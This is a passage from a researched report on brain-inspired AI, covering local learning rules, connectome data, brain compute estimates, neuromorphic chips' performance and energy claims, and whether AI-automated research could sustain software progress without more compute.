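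A simple example is a single unit with state h, input 1, weight 0.5 and target 1. Its energy is ½(h − 0.5)², so it settles at 0.5 when left free. With a pull of strength β towards the target, it minimises ½(h − 0.5)² + ½β(h − 1)². If β is 0.1, it settles at 0.545, a shift of 0.045. Dividing the shift by β gives an update of 0.45, compared with 0.50 from the exact gradient. The centred scheme also pushes the output away from the target and averages the two results, which gives 0.505.

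Predictive coding is both a theory of how the cortex works and a way to train neural networks. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network's energy is half the sum of the squared prediction errors. During training, the activities shift to reduce these errors, and each weight then changes according to the error it feeds into and the activity it carries. Each layer exchanges signals only with its neighbours, but the usual form still needs the same weights in both directions, so it avoids only some of the objections to backpropagation.

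### How far local rules have scaled

*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) combined predictive coding and equilibrium propagation in a ten-layer network. On full-size ImageNet, the correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 13.2% of test images, compared with 12.2% for the same network trained by backpropagation. The team believes this is the first time either method has worked at that scale. The result is better than AlexNet's 15.3% error in 2012 but well behind modern vision systems.

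The experiment ran on GPUs, where settling takes extra computation. In the team's tests on a smaller network, the best number of settling steps was about the number of layers, so deeper networks take longer. The method would be worthwhile if a circuit could settle through its own physics, but the team says it is unclear whether hardware could do this efficiently for predictive coding. Depth may be less of an obstacle than it was, since Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, trained predictive coding networks with up to 128 layers, though only on simple classification tasks.

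The largest result for language comes from a much less local method. *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides 24-layer Transformers into two or four modules. Each module learns separately to predict the next token, and no error signal passes between modules. They all use a copy of the final module's output layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a score for each possible token. This gives the earlier modules some guidance from the end of the network without making them wait for the later modules.

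| Model with 2 billion parameters | Perplexity (lower is better) | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation through the whole network | 20.9 | 46.1% |
| SOLO with two modules | 21.6 | 45.8% |
| SOLO with four modules | 22.2 | 45.3% |

The gap in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, narrowed as models grew. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model, using two modules cut the memory needed on each GPU from 48.9 to 32.7 gigabytes at about the same speed. With the layers spread over several GPUs, the freed memory allowed training up to 1.44 times as fast as backpropagation.

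This is useful software progress, but it is weak evidence about learning in brains or on neuromorphic chips, because backpropagation still runs through 6 or 12 layers inside each module. Dividing the network into more modules also takes more compute. Eight modules would add an estimated 89% to the compute per token in the smallest model. The largest runs used about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, and Grok 4 used nearly three million times as much.

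Other language experiments are further from practical use. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) describes a brain-inspired language model and an early attempt to train it without backpropagation through time, which carries errors back to earlier tokens. Trained this way, the model could still predict text to some extent but could no longer match concepts between languages when translating. *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (2026) presents a design, tested on a toy task, for a Transformer-like circuit that could learn through its own physics.

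Al Mubasher and Awad conclude that the largest demonstrated systems still depend on backpropagation or close relatives of it. They attribute this partly to GPUs, which handle scattered local updates poorly. Local learning rules may therefore look worse than they would on suitable chips. But few companies will build such chips until a local rule has trained something valuable.

### Maps of the brain's wiring

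Neuroscientists now have far more detailed data than Hubel and Wiesel did. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the connectome, or complete wiring diagram, of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The team had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare what a cell does with what it connects to. Later in 2025, another group released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that controls its legs and wings.

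MICrONS is a good test of whether such data help AI, because the US intelligence agencies' research arm started it in 2016 to improve machine learning by reverse-engineering the cortex. The project has given neuroscientists an exceptional dataset, but none of the inventions behind the measured software gains came from it.

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, and the size of a synapse gives some idea of its strength. The diagram doesn't show how quickly each neuron responds, or how chemicals such as dopamine change the behaviour of a whole circuit. It also records dead tissue at a single moment, so it can't show the rule that changed the synapses. Researchers mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986 and still can't simulate all of its behaviour.

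One way to fill the gaps is to train a network with the mapped wiring to perform a task. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built an artificial network with the wiring of the fly's motion-detection system, then used gradient-based training to find the missing values that let it detect motion. Its units behaved much like the real cells measured in 26 earlier studies, so the wiring evidently contains a lot of information about function. But here a standard AI method helped to explain the brain, and Gershman thinks ideas have mostly flowed in that direction, from AI to neuroscience.

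### How much computation the brain performs

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how many FLOP per second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods.

| Method | How it works | Carlsmith's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Count the signals that reach synapses and the FLOP needed to model the effect of each | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second is plausibly enough |
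| Functional | Take a part of the brain that AI can already imitate, such as the visual cortex, and scale up | Weak evidence that this range isn't much too low |
| Limit | Divide the brain's power by Landauer's minimum energy per erased bit | The true requirement is unlikely to be higher |
| Communication | Infer computation from how much information the brain moves | Potentially useful, but he did not check the estimates |

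The mechanistic range comes from multiplying three estimates. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and if each receives a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, they handle 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, that is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second. For the limit method, the brain's 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second at body temperature.

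Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the human brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. An H100 reaches about 10^15 at its peak, but it has far too little memory. At one byte per synapse, even 10^14 synapses would need 100 terabytes, about 1,250 times what an H100 holds.

These figures suggest how much hardware would be sufficient with the right software, which Carlsmith warns may be very hard to create. They don't help anyone write that software, because a count of the brain's signals leaves out what those signals achieve together. The estimate also isn't a strict minimum, since a better algorithm than the brain's might need less hardware.

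### Brain emulation and the older forecast

If researchers could copy a brain in enough detail, they might not need to understand its algorithm. In *Whole brain emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out the steps towards simulating a human brain from scans. They thought engineers could do this by extending existing technology, whereas AI seemed to need unpredictable new insights. According to the blog post *Whole Brain Emulation 2* (2014), they also expected partial results to help neuromorphic engineering, including work on pattern recognition and AI.

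Bostrom developed this point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that work towards emulation would reveal some of the brain's methods before anyone could copy a whole brain, and that engineers might combine these with ordinary software. He called any AI built on partial knowledge of the brain "neuromorphic AI", whatever chips it runs on. He worried that its makers would understand it poorly, and that faster progress on emulation might therefore make the future more dangerous.

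Events so far have not refuted the argument, but the most capable AI came from training Transformers on text. Brain scanning has advanced only from worms to flies and a tiny piece of mouse cortex. Bostrom's prediction that brain-derived AI would arrive before emulation could still prove right if language models stall. But he and Sandberg expected brain research to offer a more predictable path than AI research, and AI has advanced much faster.

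### Learning from less data

The most striking advantage brains still have over AI is how little data they need. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. The language model Chinchilla was trained on about 10,000 times as much text. A word count leaves out what children learn by seeing, touching and asking questions, but blind children also learn to speak well.

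Zador and colleagues point out that animals are born with many of the skills they need, or with a strong head start in acquiring them, after more than 500 million years of evolution. On this view, pre-training gives a model some of what animals get from evolution, as well as some of what they learn in childhood. It would be fairer to compare a person with a pre-trained model, which can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

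Evolution can't have supplied the equivalent of a trained network, however. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or some 750 megabytes. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and the brain has at least 1,000 times as many synapses as Chinchilla has weights. The genome can specify a general wiring plan, some instincts and the rules for how synapses change, but not the strength of each synapse. Evolution is therefore more like a long search for a good design and learning rule than like pre-training. If so, much of the brain's advantage may lie in methods that neuroscientists could still discover.

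Imitating the conditions in which children learn has helped AI little. In the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, many teams ordered their training text from simple to complex, as if for a growing child, and most gained nothing from it. The best entries used an improved version of the Transformer.

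## Whether neuromorphic chips can run and train leading AI models

To replace GPUs in leading AI systems, neuromorphic chips would have to run today's Transformers more cheaply or run a different kind of model that is just as good. Researchers have run language models with up to 8 billion parameters on brain-inspired chips, but trained all of those models on GPUs.

### A small language model on Loihi 2

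Loihi 2 is poorly suited to multiplying large matrices of 16-bit numbers, so Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, chose a model that avoids it. Each weight in the model's large matrices is −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale, so the chip only has to add, subtract or skip each input. The model also keeps a running memory of fixed size, much as an LSTM does, so processing a token takes the same amount of computation after 16,000 tokens of text as after 500. The model has 370 million parameters in 24 blocks, and the team put each block on its own chip.

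For comparison, the team ran two Transformers on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer that draws at most 15 watts and is used in robots and other devices. The ranges cover texts of 500 to 16,000 tokens.

| | Loihi 2, 370 million parameters | Jetson, 400-million-parameter Transformer | Jetson, 500-million-parameter Transformer (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written per second | 41.5 | 12.8–15.2 | 12.6–15.4 |
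| Energy per token written | 0.41 J | 0.72–1.2 J | 0.79–1.2 J |
| Tokens read per second | 6,632 | 849–3,153 | 627–3,861 |
| Energy per token read | 0.0037 J | 0.0068–0.0117 J | 0.0044–0.0179 J |

Loihi 2 generated text about three times as fast as the Jetson and used roughly half the energy. When processing an 8,000-token prompt, where Qwen is most efficient, Loihi 2 used only about 16% less energy.

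However, the Qwen model is much more capable, averaging 51.1% on six language tests, compared with 39.6% for the model on Loihi 2. A Transformer with 370 million parameters scored 41.1%, so most of Qwen's lead probably comes from better training. The Transformers on the Jetson also used 16-bit numbers. Most of the work in generating text one token at a time is reading weights from memory, so 8-bit weights could nearly halve the Jetson's energy use and remove most of Loihi 2's advantage.

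Abreu and colleagues call their results preliminary. They left out the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, which would take seven more chips. If power rose in proportion to the number of chips, each written token would take about 0.52 joules. Estimates from small tests can also be unreliable. They had estimated from measurements on a single chip that the whole model would use 0.059 joules per written token, but the 24-chip system used seven times as much. The team expects further optimisation to close much of that gap.

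Running the same model, an H100 used about 24 times as much energy per token as Loihi 2 to generate text, but only a quarter as much to read a 16,000-token prompt. As in the SpiNNaker2 comparison, the GPU does much better when it can process many inputs at once.

### IBM's NorthPole

IBM's NorthPole chip places memory beside computation, as the brain does, but does not use spikes. Each chip has 256 cores and 224 megabytes of memory. DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, spread an 8-billion-parameter model over 84 single-chip cards so all its weights stayed on the chips. The system served 28 users at once and generated a token for each every 2.8 milliseconds. Its six servers, including their fans and ordinary processors, drew 10 kilowatts, so each token took about 1 joule.

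With 4-bit weights, the model lost no accuracy, averaging 56.8% on 19 tests compared with 56.4% for the 16-bit original. To reach that accuracy, the team had to fine-tune it for up to two weeks. They used eight H100 GPUs for this because NorthPole is built only to run models. The paper gives no GPU results for running the same model, so we can't tell how much energy NorthPole saves compared with a GPU.

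Keeping everything on the chips also limits how much text the model can handle at once. The 84 cards can hold the working data for 28 conversations of 2,048 tokens or 14 of 4,096, about 57,000 tokens either way. A single conversation of 100,000 tokens, which an AI agent might need for a large programming task, would require more cards.

Leading models are far larger than these. DeBole and colleagues say frontier models have trillions of parameters, and they have planned a layout for a 120-billion-parameter model that uses 440 NorthPole cards in two racks. At that density, a model with a trillion parameters, such as Kimi K2.6, would need about 3,700 cards in 13 racks. At the density of the Loihi 2 experiment, it would need about 84,000 chips, or 73 machines the size of Hala Point. A single rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can hold the same model. NorthPole uses an older 12-nanometre process,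 so a version made with a newer process could probably fit more memory on each chip.

### SpikingBrain

The SpikingBrain models, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, are much larger than the one on Loihi 2, but they run on GPUs. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and replaced most of its attention mechanism with versions that need less computation. They then trained it on about 150 billion more tokens, using GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. This produced one model with 7 billion parameters, and a similar process produced another with 76 billion.

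Given a prompt of a million tokens, the smaller model began its answer 26.5 times sooner than Qwen2.5 did on the same H100s. That gain comes from the more efficient attention, not from spikes. The team also developed a way to turn the numbers that pass between layers into spikes, which lowered the smaller model's average test score from 70.0% to 68.8%. Spikes would save energy only on a chip designed for them. The team estimated this saving but did not measure it. They calculated that spikes would cut the energy for arithmetic by 85% compared with 8-bit multiplication, but they say this rests on "idealized assumptions" about the hardware.

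A 2026 successor, *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues), tested part of the claim in more detail. The team converted a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a spiking model with 5 billion parameters. The conversion took under 7,000 hours of A100 GPU time, including a second version that also handles images. The average score on eight tests fell from 65.9% to 63.5%. The team also designed a circuit for spiking matrix multiplication and simulated it down to individual logic gates. In the simulation, the circuit drew about half as much power as an 8-bit circuit and took up 71% less area.

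Halving the power would be valuable, but the saving is much smaller than the 85% calculated for the first SpikingBrain. The comparison also covers power at the same clock speed, not energy per multiplication, so the energy saving would be smaller if the spiking circuit needed more clock cycles to do the same work.

The extra training for the 7-billion-parameter model took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of Grok 4's training compute. This excludes the original training of Qwen2.5, which took much more compute.

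### When spikes save energy

In an ordinary network, each connection takes one multiply-add (a multiplication followed by an addition) per input. A spiking network processes the input over T time steps. If the sending neuron fires in a fraction s of those steps, the connection takes T × s additions, so:

spiking energy / ordinary energy ≈ T × s × (energy per addition / energy per multiply-add)

Many papers, including *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) and *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), put the energy of an addition at 0.9 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and that of a multiply-add at 4.6. These figures come from a 2014 study of 45-nanometre chips. With four time steps and a firing rate of 10%, a spiking network would use 4 × 0.1 × 0.9/4.6, or 0.08, times the energy of an ordinary one, so spikes appear to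 cut energy use 13-fold. On these figures, the ordinary network would use less energy only if the number of steps times the firing rate were above 5.1, but with four steps the maximum is 4.

But those figures are for 32-bit arithmetic, and developers now often run networks with 8-bit numbers or shorter ones. On the figures that the first SpikingBrain paper uses, an 8-bit multiply-add takes only 0.23 picojoules. A spiking network that kept 32-bit additions would lose to it whenever T × s was above 0.26. If the spiking network also switches to 8-bit weights, an addition takes just 0.03 picojoules and the advantage returns. (Both 8-bit figures are somewhat low, because a sum of thousands of weights needs a longer running total.)

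Reading the weights takes far more energy than either calculation. *STEP* (2025), a set of tools for evaluating spiking Transformers, assumes that reading one bit from a 16-megabyte cache takes 3.12 picojoules. Reading an 8-bit weight then takes 25 picojoules, over 100 times as much as the multiply-add that uses it. The table adds this energy to the formula.

| Assumption | Ordinary network, per connection | Spiking network, per spike | Spikes save energy if T × s is below | Highest firing rate over four steps |
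|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use 32-bit arithmetic | 4.6 pJ | 0.9 pJ | 5.1 | No limit |
| 8-bit ordinary network, 32-bit spiking network | 0.23 pJ | 0.9 pJ | 0.26 | 6.4% |
| Both use 8-bit arithmetic | 0.23 pJ | 0.03 pJ | 7.7 | No limit |
| Both use 8 bits and read weights from the cache | 25.2 pJ | 25.0 pJ | 1.0 | 25% |
| As above, but the ordinary chip skips the 80% of inputs that are zero | 5.0 pJ | 25.0 pJ | 0.20 | 5% |
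| Both use 8 bits, and the ordinary chip reads each weight once for 64 inputs | 0.62 pJ | 25.0 pJ | 0.025 | 0.6% |

The energy saved by adding instead of multiplying hardly matters once memory is included. Spikes save energy only if the chip reads fewer weights, and GPUs can also reduce weight reads by processing inputs in batches. The last three rows overstate the energy use of neuromorphic chips with small memories beside each core, because those memories take less energy to read than a large cache. A spiking chip could also hold a weight for several time steps instead of reading it again for every spike.

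*Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) models this energy use more fully. It compares each spiking network with an ordinary one that can represent the same number of values. Over four time steps, for example, a spiking neuron can fire zero to four times. That gives five possible values, so the matching network needs only 3-bit numbers. The model includes the energy used to store each neuron's voltage and send spikes across the chip. It assumes that sending a spike uses 3 picojoules per hop between cores, a figure based on Intel's first Loihi chip, and that sending data in a steady stream uses 0.25 picojoules per bit.

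The spiking network used less energy than an ordinary network with 80% of its values at zero only when it fired at rates below about 30% with one time step, 8% with three and 5.7% with five. The team considers a rate of 10% over four steps typical of well-known spiking networks, and that rate is too high to save energy in this model.

More time steps make a spiking network more accurate but also raise its energy use. Yan and colleagues estimated that, with three time steps, a spiking version of the image classifier VGG16 would use 1% less energy than the ordinary version, but it recognised only 82% of images in a simple test. With six steps, it recognised 93% but used an estimated 82% more energy than the ordinary version. *STEP* found that a spiking Transformer used slightly less energy for computation than an ordinary one with low-precision numbers, but more once memory was included. Both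 studies estimated energy use with hardware models rather than measuring it on chips.

Analogue in-memory computing could change the result, because a crossbar does not have to read its weights. In simulations, *SpikeSim* (2022) found that spiking networks running for three to five steps on crossbars used less energy than 4-bit ordinary networks of equal accuracy. But the circuits that hold the neurons' voltages between steps needed about 1,000 times as much area as the corresponding circuits in the ordinary design.

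According to Intel's figures, Hala Point uses about 6.8 picojoules per connection at its maximum power and speed. An H100 at its peak uses about 1.4 picojoules for a 16-bit multiply-add. By this rough comparison, Hala Point uses less energy if T × s is below about 0.21, or about 0.10 if the H100 uses 8-bit numbers. An H100 gets near its peak only with large batches, so these thresholds are higher when inputs arrive one at a time.

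### Training a spiking network

A spike has no usable slope, so researchers train spiking networks with the surrogate gradients described earlier. The neuron still fires or stays silent, but the backward pass might use a slope that is 1 at the threshold and falls steadily to 0 at a distance of 1 on either side. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a neuron stays silent at a voltage of 0.8. The true slope is 0, but the surrogate slope is 0.8. If the error for the neuron's output is −0.5, the weight on an active input gets a gradient of −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.04, which brings the neuron slightly closer to firing next time.

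This method works, but it makes training slower and uses more memory. The computer must run every example through all T time steps and store the neurons' voltages at each step for the backward pass, so storing them for four steps takes roughly four times as much memory as for one. Each step must also wait for the one before, which makes poor use of a GPU. Pan and colleagues therefore consider conventional spiking neurons poorly suited to large-scale training.

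The alternative is to train an ordinary network and convert it to a spiking one. The simplest conversion turns each value into a firing rate, so 0.6 becomes three spikes in five time steps. Training takes no more computation than usual, but the spiking network takes longer to run. Matching all 256 values of an 8-bit number this way takes 255 time steps. Researchers usually accept less precision, but converted networks still tend to need more spikes than those trained directly with spikes. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) examined five image classifiers. T × s was between 0.41 and 0.68 for four of them but 2.87 for the fifth, whose weights came from an ordinary network. *Enabling Spike-based Backpropagation for Training Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2019) calculated that networks trained directly with spikes used 2.3 to 7.8 times less energy for computation than converted ones.

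SpikingBrain's conversion needs fewer spikes because it can write numbers in binary. The value 5 is 101 in binary, so it takes two spikes over three steps instead of five spikes over five steps. The chip then has to give each step a different weight. During training, the model skips the time steps and uses whole numbers, so GPUs can train it efficiently.

Neither method trains a large model on a neuromorphic chip. *A High Energy-Efficiency Multi-core Neuromorphic Architecture for Deep SNN Training* (2024) describes a neuromorphic chip designed for training and tests it in simulation on three image classifiers. In the forward pass, 80–90% of the possible spikes were absent, so the chip could skip most of the work. The errors in the backward pass were much harder to skip. In the largest network, only 1% of the error values for the neurons' voltages were zero. An event-driven chip would therefore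 probably save less energy when training a model than when running a finished one. Local learning rules could avoid the backward pass, but nobody has trained a competitive language model with them.

### Baselines, noise and software

Weak comparisons between spiking and ordinary neural networks remain common. *Is Conventional SNN Really Efficient?* (2023) pointed out that studies of spiking networks often ignore how much ordinary networks gain from using fewer bits per number. *SpikeAD* (2026), which describes a spiking system for detecting small objects, still uses 32-bit arithmetic as its baseline and calculates energy from operation counts.

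Energy measurements can also be hard to compare. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) reports 13 nanojoules for each spike delivered to a neuron, compared with 48 for an earlier system. But the lower figure covers only the main chips, while the higher one includes external memory and other parts of the board. Both figures are over 10,000 times the 0.9 picojoules that many papers assume for an addition, though these systems simulate brain tissue, which involves much more than adding weights.

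NeuroBench is a set of common tests for comparing neuromorphic designs, developed by researchers from universities and companies. One part counts a network's operations and memory, whatever hardware it runs on, and another measures the speed and energy use of complete systems. Its first tasks were small, such as recognising spoken keywords and predicting arm movements from brain signals, so a good score on them is little evidence that a design can run a large language model.

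Analogue chips are also noisy. In the earlier crossbar example, two currents of 2 and 3 microamperes add up to 5. If the first device conducts 10% too well, the total is 5.2, an error of 4%. Developers can train a network to tolerate such errors when it runs. Training on the chip is harder because it depends on a long series of tiny weight changes, and a change smaller than the device's random variation may have no effect.

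GPU developers also have much better software. To run their model on Loihi 2, Abreu and colleagues had to write low-level programs for the neurons and approximate standard functions using whole numbers. Even calculating a sum of squares, which takes one line of code on a GPU, required dedicated neurons connected to all the other neurons in the layer. The problem is milder for makers of conventional chips. SpikingBrain's developers had to use old versions of common AI software on MetaX's GPUs, but still reached 23.4% of peak speed, compared with 25.8% on Nvidia's A800.

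### Where neuromorphic chips do well

Neuromorphic chips are most useful when data arrive irregularly, the answer is needed quickly and power is scarce. An event camera suits these conditions because each of its pixels sends a signal only when the brightness changes. An ordinary camera with 10,000 pixels that takes 1,000 pictures a second produces 10 million values a second. If only 1% of the pixels change from one picture to the next, an event camera sends 100,000 signals a second, and a spiking chip can process each one as it arrives.

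SynSense sells a development kit for a chip that combines an event-based camera with a spiking processor, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision* (2021). The chip uses very little power, but it has low numerical precision and its results differ slightly from those of the same network in simulation. These limitations may be acceptable for detecting a gesture or a moving object, where a small network is enough.

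Loihi 2 has also done well at processing sound and video. Abreu and colleagues, some of whom work at Intel, cite tests in which it was orders of magnitude faster and more efficient than the best alternatives. As in robot control, inputs arrive one at a time, and the networks are small enough to fit in the memory beside the cores.

Neuromorphic machines face stronger competition in simulating brains, which engineers also built them to do. The 13-nanojoule result came from IPUs, AI chips that spread their memory among many cores but were not designed for spikes. The record is 9 nanojoules, but that is an estimate for only part of a reprogrammable chip.

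Companies have not yet turned the larger systems into ordinary commercial products. Intel introduced Loihi 2 as a research chip and described its open-source software as a step towards commercial viability. IBM's NorthPole rack can serve models through the company's cloud software, but IBM still describes the rack as a research prototype.

### What would show that the chips are ready

For running models, the most useful next test would be to compare NorthPole with current Nvidia chips on the 120-billion-parameter model that IBM has planned for NorthPole. Both could run it with 4-bit weights, many simultaneous users and conversations of at least 100,000 tokens. Researchers should measure the whole system's electricity use and include the price of the hardware, since two racks of cards may cost more than they save in electricity. A clear win for NorthPole would make neuromorphic hardware a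 serious option for serving large models. A spiking chip would have to pass the same test to show that spikes help, since NorthPole doesn't use them.

Training needs a separate test. Researchers could train spiking models of several sizes on neuromorphic hardware, from scratch rather than from Qwen or another trained Transformer, and fit a scaling law to the results. A run of 10^21 FLOP would be tiny by frontier standards but large enough to compare the models with good Transformers. If the spiking models reached the same loss for less money and energy, and their advantage held or grew with each tenfold increase in compute, developers would have a reason to try a much larger run.

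## Whether software gains would continue if computation stopped growing

If AI companies ran short of electricity, chips or money and their computing power stopped growing, further progress would have to come from software. Some researchers think progress could still speed up once AI systems can do AI research, because better software would let the same chips run more of these systems, or smarter ones, which would then improve the software again. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers it plausible that this feedback would keep accelerating progress even with hardware held constant, and calls the result a software intelligence explosion. Others expect the feedback to fade because good ideas get harder to find, or because finding and using them takes ever more computation.

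### The returns to research

Much of the dispute is about r, which measures the returns to research. If cumulative research effort doubles, the efficiency of AI software rises by a factor of 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r is 1, quadruples if r is 2, and rises by 41% if r is 0.5.

Suppose that AI has replaced human researchers, hardware is fixed, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. Suppose also that past research effort totals 100 units. If r is 2, the total must reach 141 units for the next doubling of efficiency, which is 41 more, and 200 for the one after, which is another 59. The second doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the first, but twice as many AI researchers do it, so it takes only 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, the total must reach 400 units for the next doubling, which is 300 more, and 1,600 for the one after, which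 is another 1,200. The work quadruples while the workforce only doubles, so the second doubling takes twice as long as the first.

| Doubling of efficiency | Months needed if r = 2 | Months needed if r = 1 | Months needed if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| Third | 6.0 | 12 | 48 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 96 |
| Fifth | 3.0 | 12 | 192 |

If r is 2, the doubling times add up to no more than 41 months, however many doublings there are. The formula therefore gives infinite efficiency at 41 months, so it must break down at some point. Progress would accelerate much less if r were only slightly above 1. At 1.1, each doubling would take only 6% less time than the last.

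The example also assumes that AI can do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models the period before AI can do so, when some tasks still need people. Because the tasks complement each other, running more copies of an AI that can do only some of them helps less and less. More capable AI also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

### Estimates of r

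Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r in two ways in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They first used the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimate was above 1 in all three fields, but the uncertainty was very large.

They then estimated r from OpenAI's spending on compute and its number of staff. If software efficiency grows at a steady rate, r is its log growth rate divided by that of research inputs. OpenAI's compute grew 3.7× a year (1.3 in natural logarithms) and its staff 2.3× (0.85). Compute took about two thirds of research spending, so the weighted average growth of inputs is 1.15. Software efficiency grew 3× a year (1.1), which makes r about 0.96.

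A faster measured rate of software progress raises r, because it means the same research effort achieved more. At Ho's best guess of 10× a year, r would be 2.0. Whitfill's criticism of the older data would allow a rate of 1.1× a year, which would put r under 0.1. Ho also warns that progress may have been slower before the recent rise of post-training, so it may be wrong to compare the 10× rate with research inputs from earlier years.

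The measures of research input are uncertain too. A count of language papers leaves out work borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision and carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. Similarly, a measure based on OpenAI's staff and spending leaves out the academic research it draws on. Ho and Whitfill think academic inputs have probably grown more slowly, in which case the true r is higher than their estimate.

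### Computation for experiments

AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies total effort by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. Ho and Whitfill therefore cut r to a third of its original value. Their estimate of 0.96 becomes 0.32, and even the estimate of 2.0 based on faster software progress becomes 0.67.

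The result depends heavily on the weight given to compute. An earlier calculation for the forum post *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* assumed that a tenfold cut in compute would slow progress only 2.5-fold, which gives compute a weight of 0.4. On that assumption, r would fall from 2.0 to 1.2 and progress would still accelerate.

Both calculations assume that the weights stay the same as AI labour becomes abundant. Labour's weight should grow if careful thought can replace experiments, but if researchers always need experiments to test their ideas, extra researchers will soon be waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, investigated this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline model suggests that compute and labour can replace each other.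 When they accounted for the growing size of leading models, they found that research needs both.

The second model reflects the possibility that useful experiments must be about as large as the models they are meant to improve. Tom Davidson of Forethought points out that if the most important experiments take about as much compute as training a leading model, companies can't run more of them than before, because leading models have grown along with compute. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

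Software progress could be very rapid even with a strong compute bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a standard economic formula in which labour and compute are mild complements. With its parameter of −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress by about 30 times, so a decade of progress would take four months. (If labour and compute have equal weights, the limit is 0.5^(1/−0.2), or 32.)

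A reader commenting on the forum version, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, doubts that such a limit means much. In a world with today's chips but only one, very slow, AI researcher, the same formula would limit the benefit of adding billions of superintelligent researchers to about 30 times that one person's progress, which is hard to believe. The limit depends on using today's ratio of researchers to chips as the starting point, and nobody has shown that this is the right ratio to use.

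In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute for the experiments in each original paper. Nine took almost none, in some cases because they produce exactly the same result faster and so need no large training run to check. The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. About half of the innovations would have been possible even if nobody could have used more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or more hardware than eight H100s.

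This suggests that fixed compute would not stop software research. But Barnett counted every innovation equally, regardless of its importance, and left out failed experiments and later tests at larger scales. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the compute required grew 2.5× a year. If that continues, a typical one will take 10^24 FLOP in 2028. The compute used to train Grok 4 would be enough for 500 typical innovations that year, but only about one by 2035.

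Better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs, as Forethought points out, so a company with fixed hardware could run more experiments each year. The extra experiments help if small ones are informative enough, but they help less if researchers must test every idea at the scale of the largest models.

### Gains that appear only in larger runs

Even if AI researchers found better algorithms, developers might need larger training runs to benefit from them. As the extrapolations by Gundlach and colleagues suggest, much of the measured software progress may have come from a few designs whose advantage grew with compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the problem with an extreme formula:

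capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100 and A rises from 50 to 100, capability rises from 5,000 to 10,000. If A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000 because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms.

Davidson lowered his estimate of r for a related reason. Each increase in hardware may have let researchers find easy gains at a scale nobody had explored, and with fixed hardware there would be no new scales. Before this adjustment, his median estimate was about 3, much higher than the figure calculated from OpenAI's inputs.

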